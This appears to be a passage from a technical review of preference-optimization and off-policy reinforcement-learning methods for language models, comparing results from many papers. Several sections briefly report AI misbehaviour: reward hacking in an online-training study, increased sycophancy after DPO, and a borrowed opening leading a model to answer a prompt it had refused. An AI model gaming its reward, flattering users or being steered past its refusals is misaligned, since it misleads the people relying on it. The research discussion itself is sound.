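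The theorem explains the loss of variety better than it explains the collapse. A policy with only one good answer per problem would still score well in training, yet the language models' training accuracy collapsed too. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a model needs variety to handle many different problems. It seems at least as likely that continually pushing down the probability of old failures damaged shared parameters, which is how Le Roux and colleagues explain the collapse of plain REINFORCE.

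Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every update, which is SFT on all the samples, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets this extra term as imitation of an older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that, when the reward includes a KL penalty, the term also guards against overrating responses that the data hardly cover. With the lower baseline, the paper's performance guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained model should match, rather than every policy the model could become.

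### How much weight should bad responses get?

Le Roux and colleagues found that TOPR was most accurate on both GSM8K and MATH when correct solutions had only 10–20% of the total weight. This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, whose Asymmetric REINFORCE collapsed when the baseline was at the average reward. That baseline gives correct and incorrect solutions 50% of the weight each.

The likely reason is that TOPR's push against old failures can fade, so giving failures more weight is no longer dangerous, and they contain useful information. Fresh samples should also make it safe to give failures more weight. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own new answers to medical questions and got the best results by giving below-average answers five times the weight of above-average ones. On one of the two datasets, this raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with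 a reference answer, from 0.301 with equal weights to about 0.336.

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) has a more extreme result. Giving selected tokens in Qwen3-1.7B's own samples a constant negative score steadily improved its AIME24 results, while a constant positive score shrank its responses to almost nothing within 40 steps. But a constant score on every token of fresh samples would produce an average update of zero, so these effects must come from the choice of tokens or from sampling noise. They are therefore weak evidence about the value of bad responses themselves.

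Off-policy failures can also be useful if something limits how far the policy moves. In a robotics experiment, *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) used a fixed dataset with many failed attempts. Imitating all the data while lowering the probability of rejected actions worked significantly better than imitation alone, whereas further raising the probability of accepted actions hardly helped. The dataset was designed to make this effect strong.

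### Asynchronous training

When a system generates new samples while still training on earlier ones, importance weighting requires the probability each token had when it was sampled. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid needing those probabilities by reweighting the responses.

The simpler method, SPO, multiplies the weight of below-average responses by 0.2. ASymPO divides each response's loss by its current average negative log probability per token. A response with an average log probability of −0.5 per token therefore gets a weight of 2, and one with an average of −5 gets 0.2. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 4,000 MATH problems. GPG is another method without importance weights.

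| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| GPG | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| GRPO, with old probabilities | 37.45 | 30.84 | 45.52 |
| SPO | 36.41 | 29.61 | 45.45 |
| ASymPO | 36.98 | 31.70 | 45.07 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapses to old failed responses whose log probabilities have become so low that they dominate the loss. But a large loss doesn't by itself mean a large gradient, since the gradient on a token's logit can't exceed the token's weight. The experiment shows that weakening updates from bad responses, even by a crude fixed factor, is enough to prevent collapse. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) uses a similar approach to train models that operate mobile apps, restricting updates from old data only when they lower a probability.

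### Giving each response a target

The push against a bad response can also have a natural end point. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the same exact solution of the KL-penalized objective as DPO, with the lagged sampling model $\mu$ as the reference. Their method, OAPL, minimizes

$$\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{\,r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

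where $G$ is the number of samples for the prompt. OAPL estimates the constant that cancels in DPO, which gives every response its own target log-ratio. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, rewards are 1 and 0, and beta is 1. The targets then make each correct solution 1.9 times as likely as before and each incorrect one 0.7 times as likely. If training pushes an incorrect solution below its target, the loss pulls it back up.

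Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with OAPL, refreshing the sampling model every 50 updates. OAPL outperformed GRPO on problems from three mathematics competitions, although GRPO's samples were at most one update old. Training remained stable when they refreshed the sampling model every 100 updates.

In a coding experiment, the lag reached about 400 updates. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting point, on LiveCodeBench. It used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison slightly favors OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score. Still, these results show that reasoning models can learn from quite old samples, both good and bad.

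### Responses from a different model

Tan and Li (2025), in *Improving DAPO from a Mixed-Policy Perspective*, go beyond old samples and add responses from a separate, well-trained guiding model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. For the guiding model's responses, they replace each token's importance ratio $\rho$ with $\rho/(\rho+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. The gradient of the token's log probability then has a weight of

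$$\frac{\gamma\rho}{(\rho+\gamma)^2}$$

They expect this to produce large steps early in training, when the policy finds the guiding model's text unlikely. This holds only for moderately unlikely text. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight rises from 0.08 at $\rho = 1$ to 0.25 at $\rho = 0.1$, but falls to 0.01 at $\rho = 0.001$. The formula weights good and bad responses the same way, so it limits the push against very unlikely bad text but also gives little weight to very unlikely good text.

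A second version scores the policy's own failures against the guiding model's responses. This is much like using pairs with an off-policy chosen response and an on-policy rejected one. Tan and Li give a convergence argument for both versions but no experiments.

### What carries over to preference pairs

A DPO pair resembles a group of two responses with the baseline at their average reward, since the chosen and rejected responses get equal and opposite weights. Asymmetric REINFORCE collapses with the baseline at this point. But DPO's updates get smaller as its weight $w$ shrinks, which probably explains why DPO held up better than plain REINFORCE on GSM8K.

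DPO scales its updates to both responses by the same weight, which shrinks as the margin between them grows. If the rejected response's probability falls far enough, DPO therefore also stops raising the chosen response's probability. TOPR would stop lowering the rejected response while continuing to raise the chosen one, which DPO can't do without a change to its loss. DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected side, is the closest equivalent of SPO. Lowering the baseline would add an SFT term on both responses, so it is not quite the same as adding one on the chosen response alone.

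A negative reward in these mathematics experiments also means something different from a rejection in a preference pair. The negative reward marks a wrong answer, whereas a rejected response is only worse than its partner and may still be a good refusal or explanation that the model should keep giving.

The results don't justify discarding off-policy rejected responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that a negative gradient helped even on fixed data, though it moved the policy further from the reference model. But the reinforcement learning results provide little direct evidence about rejected text from other models. Le Roux and colleagues used only the model's own samples in their solution-writing experiments, and they expected numerical difficulties with data from a different source. If another model gives each of 300 tokens a probability of 0.7 and the policy gives each 0.5, TOPR's weight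 on that response as a negative example is about $e^{-101}$. The response would have effectively no influence from the first step, leaving only SFT on the good responses.

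## How should on-policy and off-policy pairs be mixed and ordered?

Developers can mix on-policy and off-policy responses within a pair, across the pairs of a dataset, or across stages of training. The comparison of the four combinations covered mixing within a pair. For the other two, developers have to decide how much of the dataset should be the model's own text and whether that text should come early or late in training.

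### Adding a small share of on-policy text

Pan and colleagues sampled rejected responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model they were training, and mixed them into their off-policy data. They tried shares of 10% and 20% at two quality levels for the chosen responses, as scored by the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Average score of chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
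|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4 | 56.7 | 82.2 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2 | 56.4 | 81.9 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 56.2 | 80.0 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

With good chosen responses, the first 10% added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval, and the second 10% added nothing. With poor ones, the first 10% added only 1.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy text amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. TruthfulQA fell by about two points with good chosen responses, while MMLU and IFEval moved by at most 0.7 in either case.

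Both baselines complicate the comparison. The 34.5 baseline comes from a run whose rejected responses were the second-worst of five. Using the worst ones gave 36.5 without any on-policy text, so up to 2 points of the gain could come from worse rejected responses. The lower baseline seems to be mislabelled. In the paper's other results, an average score of −4.18 belongs to the medium-quality chosen responses, but the benchmark scores in this row match the run with low-quality ones. If the medium run is the right baseline, the AlpacaEval gain is 1.0 point, and TruthfulQA fell in that comparison too, from 58.0 to 56.2.

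Pan and colleagues stopped at 20% because other researchers had reported instability at higher percentages. The plateau between 10% and 20% therefore doesn't show what happens at 50% or 100%.

### Proportions in open models

*Tulu 3* (2024) compares three preference datasets built from the same prompts. The first contained only other models' responses. In the second, labeled "strictly on-policy", each pair had one response from the 8-billion-parameter SFT model and one from a different model. The third combined the first two so that every model contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses raised the average benchmark score above that of the fully off-policy dataset. This doesn't show that both responses should come from the SFT model, because even the "strictly on-policy" pairs included one response from another model.

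In the final 8B mix, 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (7%) came from the on-policy set. The share for the 70B model was 6%.

The developers' best mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. The developers suggest that most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the 70B model. If so, a fixed off-policy dataset becomes less useful as the policy gets stronger.

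OLMo 2 kept the Tülu 3 approach. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports sampling separate on-policy sets for the 7B and 13B models from development versions of the SFT models, so the samples were on-policy only in the loose sense.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for the next generation, the developers first updated the models that generated the responses, but this brought no improvement over the OLMo 2 data. Judged pairs did much better once the developers also aimed for a large contrast between the two responses. The final data, described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), combined 125,000 of these judged pairs with 125,000 delta learning pairs from Qwen3 models and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The two large sets improved different skills, and the best amount of data varied by task.

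The two kinds of pairs also affected sycophancy differently. DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7B model went along with what the user believed, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo the increase. Training on the judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta learning pairs alone.

Other developers use a single source. For the Russian-language model in *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the team sampled 16 responses per instruction from the SFT model and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which gave 100,000 fully on-policy pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used only off-policy pairs, also from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and found that DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model, which suggests that the data was not the cause. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model,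 which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Turning off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts solved the problem.

The share of on-policy pairs in these recipes ranges from none to all. Only the Tülu 3 comparison shows that one proportion works better than another. The other recipes show only that the proportion they used can work.

### Weighting pairs by their probability

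Another approach, weighted preference optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), keeps the off-policy pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to generate. If training repeatedly sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and kept only those already in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that policy. WPO imitates this by multiplying the DPO loss on each pair by $w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)$, where the weights are based on those probabilities.

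The probability of a whole response is too small to serve as a weight, so WPO uses an average over tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. It keeps the model's own responses from losing weight just because the model spreads probability over many tokens. For the earlier vocabulary with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the denominator is 0.54, so the most likely token contributes a factor of 1.30 and the least likely a factor of 0.02. The weight of a response is the geometric mean of its tokens' factors. Training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

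Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on UltraFeedback and on data built following the DNO method, in which GPT-4-turbo scored five of the policy's responses and one of its own for each prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs with beta at 0.01.

| Data | Loss | Mistral-7B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 9.5 | 26.0 |
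| UltraFeedback | DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| UltraFeedback | WPO | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| Own samples and GPT-4-turbo's | DPO | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Own samples and GPT-4-turbo's | WPO | 42.0 | 45.8 |
| Both datasets | WPO | 43.1 | 48.6 |

Weighting added 2 to 6 points, while changing the data added about 16 under plain DPO. The larger gain is hard to attribute to mixing, because the new data also had different labels and included responses from a strong model, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo also labelled all the training responses, and AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's.

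When Zhou and colleagues trained with WPO, the mixed pool also beat purely on-policy and purely off-policy data. Off-policy data alone worked slightly better than on-policy data alone for Mistral, while the reverse was true for Llama. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the poor quality of Mistral's own samples.

The WPO paper also tested weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both. Using only the chosen response's weight always did worse than full WPO, and usually worse than plain DPO. The paper concludes that on-policy data is important for rejected responses and less important for chosen ones.

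The results fit the squeezing account, since the rejected weight reduces how hard training pushes down text that is already unlikely. The chosen weight gives the least influence to good responses that are new to the model. But each variant scales the whole pair without replacing any text, so the results are only indirect evidence about where rejected responses should come from.

One-sided weights also change what training aims at. If the weights stay fixed, the derivation for fixed sources gives these optimal policies:

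$$\text{chosen weight only: } \pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{W\,w}{L}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad \text{rejected weight only: } \pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{W}{L\,w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The first favours text to which the model already assigns high probability, and the second favours text to which it assigns low probability. Using both weights leaves the optimum unchanged, because a pair in which $a$ beats $b$ then has the same weight as one in which $b$ beats $a$. The difference between the one-sided variants may therefore come partly from their bias towards likely or unlikely text. In WPO the weights change during training, so the formulas describe only a tendency.

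WPO isn't an exact correction for off-policy data either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction would divide the policy's probability by that of the model that wrote the response. WPO leaves out the second probability, which is harmless only if the original model assigned all responses equal probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the paper's experiments.

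### Borrowing the first few words

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines off-policy and on-policy text within each response. A stronger model writes the first few tokens, and the policy writes the rest. The opening influences what follows. Across Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the full text, though this includes short responses for which the two rewards were identical.

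In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied two, four or eight tokens, and the policy completed five responses per prompt. The reward model ArmoRM then picked the best and worst for ordinary DPO. The table compares this with using either model's responses alone. The likelihood weight comes from WPO.

| Responses | Reward, Llama-3-8B | Likelihood weight, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Reward, Gemma-2-9B | Likelihood weight, Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-2-9B |
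|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Policy's own | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Policy's, after Qwen's opening | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

For Gemma, the borrowed opening closed three-quarters of the reward gap between the two models with almost no loss of likelihood. As openings got longer, the reward rose until about 50 tokens, but most of the gain came from the first ten, and the likelihood kept falling. AlpacaEval scores were best with openings of two to ten tokens.

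Part of the advantage may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their own method but used published settings for on-policy DPO. They also sampled the continuations at a temperature of 0.6 and the on-policy responses at 0.8. With both at 0.8, Gemma scored 70.6, and the lead fell from 3.5 points to 2.2. The method also scored higher with two other prompt sets and two other strong models. Gemma-2-2B scored 56.1 with the method and 50.4 with its own samples.

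In one of the paper's examples, the model had declined to describe a specific event. Given the opening "A few years ago", it wrote a detailed account, which earned a higher reward. A few borrowed words can therefore lead a model to answer a prompt it had refused. Wang and colleagues note that they didn't test safety.

They also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's full responses in its own words. The rewritten responses had a likelihood weight of only 0.68, and DPO on them scored 68.4, no better than ordinary on-policy DPO. Training on them with WPO instead raised the score to 75.7. WPO added only 1.2 points for responses with borrowed openings, as expected if weighting matters most when the text is unlikely.

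WPO did poorly with Llama in these experiments. Llama scored 36.1 when trained on a mixed pool and only 37.4 when trained on responses with borrowed openings. Wang and colleagues take the first result as a sign that combining the two sources doesn't always work. But Llama scored 50.6 with plain DPO on the second dataset, so the loss or its settings are a more likely cause than the mixture. Zhou and colleagues also got good results from Llama with a similar mixed pool.

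### Off-policy first or on-policy first?

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested all four sequences of on-policy and off-policy pairs across two training stages. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B after SFT only, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, which the researchers first trained with SFT. Off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pairs. The reference model for each stage was the model at the start of that stage, and beta was 0.01. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

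| First stage | Second stage | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first stage, Llama gained 3.1 points from off-policy pairs and 9.5 from on-policy pairs. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs (12.7 points) than from on-policy pairs (5.6). Phi-2 gained 0.2 points from off-policy pairs and lost 1.6 with on-policy pairs.

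The best sequence differed for each model. Llama did best with on-policy pairs in both stages, and Phi-2 with off-policy pairs in both. Zephyr did best by far with off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second, scoring 11 points higher than with the reverse order. The two orders also differ in their data, however, because when the on-policy stage comes second, an already improved model writes the responses.

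The evidence from Phi-2 is weak. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on a score near 5% is roughly 0.8 points, and most of Phi-2's differences are not much larger than that.

### The two-stage hypothesis

The researchers explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes good responses, so it can learn little from its own samples and needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes some good responses and benefits most from high-quality text. On this account, Llama starts in the second stage, Phi-2 stays in the first, and Zephyr moves from the first to the second after training on off-policy pairs.

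To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of being on-policy, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. Its responses were also higher quality, since GPT-4-turbo preferred a random one to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time.

| Data for Zephyr | Gain as the first stage | Gain as the second stage, after UltraFeedback |
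|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama's responses | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The reversal fits the hypothesis, but it has two other possible explanations. The first is that UltraFeedback's second stage seems to have reused the first stage's pairs, while the other two datasets were new to the model, so its low gain of 3.0 points may reflect repetition. UltraFeedback added 8.5 points when it followed a stage of on-policy training.

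The second concerns the meaning of "diversity". The researchers measure it by the difference in log probability between the chosen and rejected responses, which is a kind of contrast within a pair rather than a measure of the dataset's coverage. The first-stage result could therefore mean that a weak model needs pairs with a clear contrast, which would match the delta learning results.

### Locating the boundary

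To decide which data a model needs, the researchers propose a boundary measurement algorithm:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the first two with each of the second two.
3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the off-policy responses win more often, train on them. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

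They used 2,000 prompts, which makes 8,000 comparisons, and put the cost at 3.2% of one training epoch.

The theory behind the algorithm defines an ideal text distribution $\pi_G$ by

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The better training source is the one that more often ranks pairs of responses as this distribution would. To avoid calculating probabilities for an unknown mixture of models, the researchers assume that each source finds its own responses more likely than the other's. The ranking test then only requires counting how often the judge prefers each source's responses. In effect, the algorithm selects the source that writes better responses and doesn't measure diversity.

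The table shows the share of comparisons won by the model's own responses. (The paper's caption defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits its numbers.)

| Model | Before training | After off-policy training | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A score above 0.5 means on-policy pairs should work better, and this rule predicted the better choice in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after on-policy training. Its score was 0.58, but off-policy pairs added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs added 5.5. The researchers attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4-turbo preferred only 46% of the time. That test was harder, though, because it seems to have compared random Zephyr responses with UltraFeedback's chosen ones.

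Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B scored below 0.5 throughout, and off-policy pairs were better for both at every point. Pythia's win rates were all below 3%, so its results add little. Most of the pattern held when the main experiment was repeated with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. The exception was Llama, whose score of 0.66 indicated a switch from off-policy to on-policy pairs, but whose win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 after that switch. The score can't predict this kind of instability.

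The recommendation also depends on the judge and the off-policy dataset, so the same model can be in different stages for different datasets. UltraFeedback's responses come from a range of older models, whereas the off-policy responses in the InCo-DPO experiments came from Qwen2.5-72B and had higher average rewards than those of Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B. Choosing the higher-scoring source would probably have meant using Qwen's responses, yet both models improved more from their own. For the less thoroughly trained Mistral-7B, Qwen's responses were much better. The quality of the two sources therefore seems to be a good guide for weak models, but for extensively trained models, a large mismatch in style can outweigh a moderate advantage in quality.

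The researchers acknowledge that a sudden switch may be cruder than a gradual blend. *ROAD* (2026) develops such a blend for reinforcement learning in general. It raises the share of offline data when errors on online data are large, which indicates instability, and shifts toward online data later in training. Its theory also supports starting with mostly offline data, but doesn't establish when a language model should change over.

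### Does cautious offline training make later online training safer?

An offline stage also determines the starting point for any online training that follows. Olmo 3 reports that reinforcement learning progressed more reliably when it started from a DPO model trained on length-controlled pairs. People also commonly assume that a high beta is safer because it keeps the policy close to the text on which the reward model is accurate.

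Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of beta, then trained each version online on GSM8K problems. Three small reward models supplied the online reward, and the researchers measured true performance against exact answers. They looked for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without improving at the task. They measured this by adding up the periods in which the learned reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of true accuracy.

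| Beta in offline training | Reward hacking score | Policy entropy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | About 0.81–0.82 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | About 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | About 0.81–0.82 |

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high beta reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and that the narrower policy then finds flaws in the reward models faster. Their results don't support this mechanism. Entropy hardly differed between the three models, and it rose during online training in the model with the highest beta. Their proof also shows that entropy never falls as beta rises, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to establish.

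Even the basic result is uncertain. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The offline beta also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so either stage could have caused the difference. The score counts only positive gaps, but the gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest beta. A gap that large suggests that the measure was dividing by a starting reward close to zero.

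The study is a reason not to assume that a high beta in offline training prevents reward hacking later, but it doesn't justify choosing a low beta. All three models trained on the same pairs, so the study provides no evidence about which source of pairs should come first.

### Choosing data for a particular model

A developer can first compare the model's samples head-to-head with the best available off-policy responses. This takes a few thousand judgments and no training. The table lists what the experiments suggest for different situations, along with the models and judges each suggestion is based on.

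| Situation | Data to try first | Trained models | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model usually loses to the off-policy responses and has had little training beyond SFT | Off-policy pairs, then repeat the comparison before a second stage | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B; weaker evidence from Phi-2 (2.7B) and Qwen2.5-1.5B | PairRM; ArmoRM for Mistral-7B |
| The model usually wins | On-policy pairs, with new samples for each stage | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM |
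| The model is already well trained, but a much stronger one is available | Own samples, with the stronger model's responses in the pool or a few words of its text as an opening | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4-turbo for the pool; ArmoRM for the openings |
| A good off-policy dataset already exists | The same dataset with about 10% on-policy rejected responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
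| Generating new responses is too expensive | Off-policy pairs weighted by likelihood | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4 |

All of these models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the main evidence in every row is AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to general requests, so the suggestions may not carry over to mathematics, safety or factual accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the 10% of on-policy text that improved AlpacaEval and GSM8K scores lowered the TruthfulQA score.
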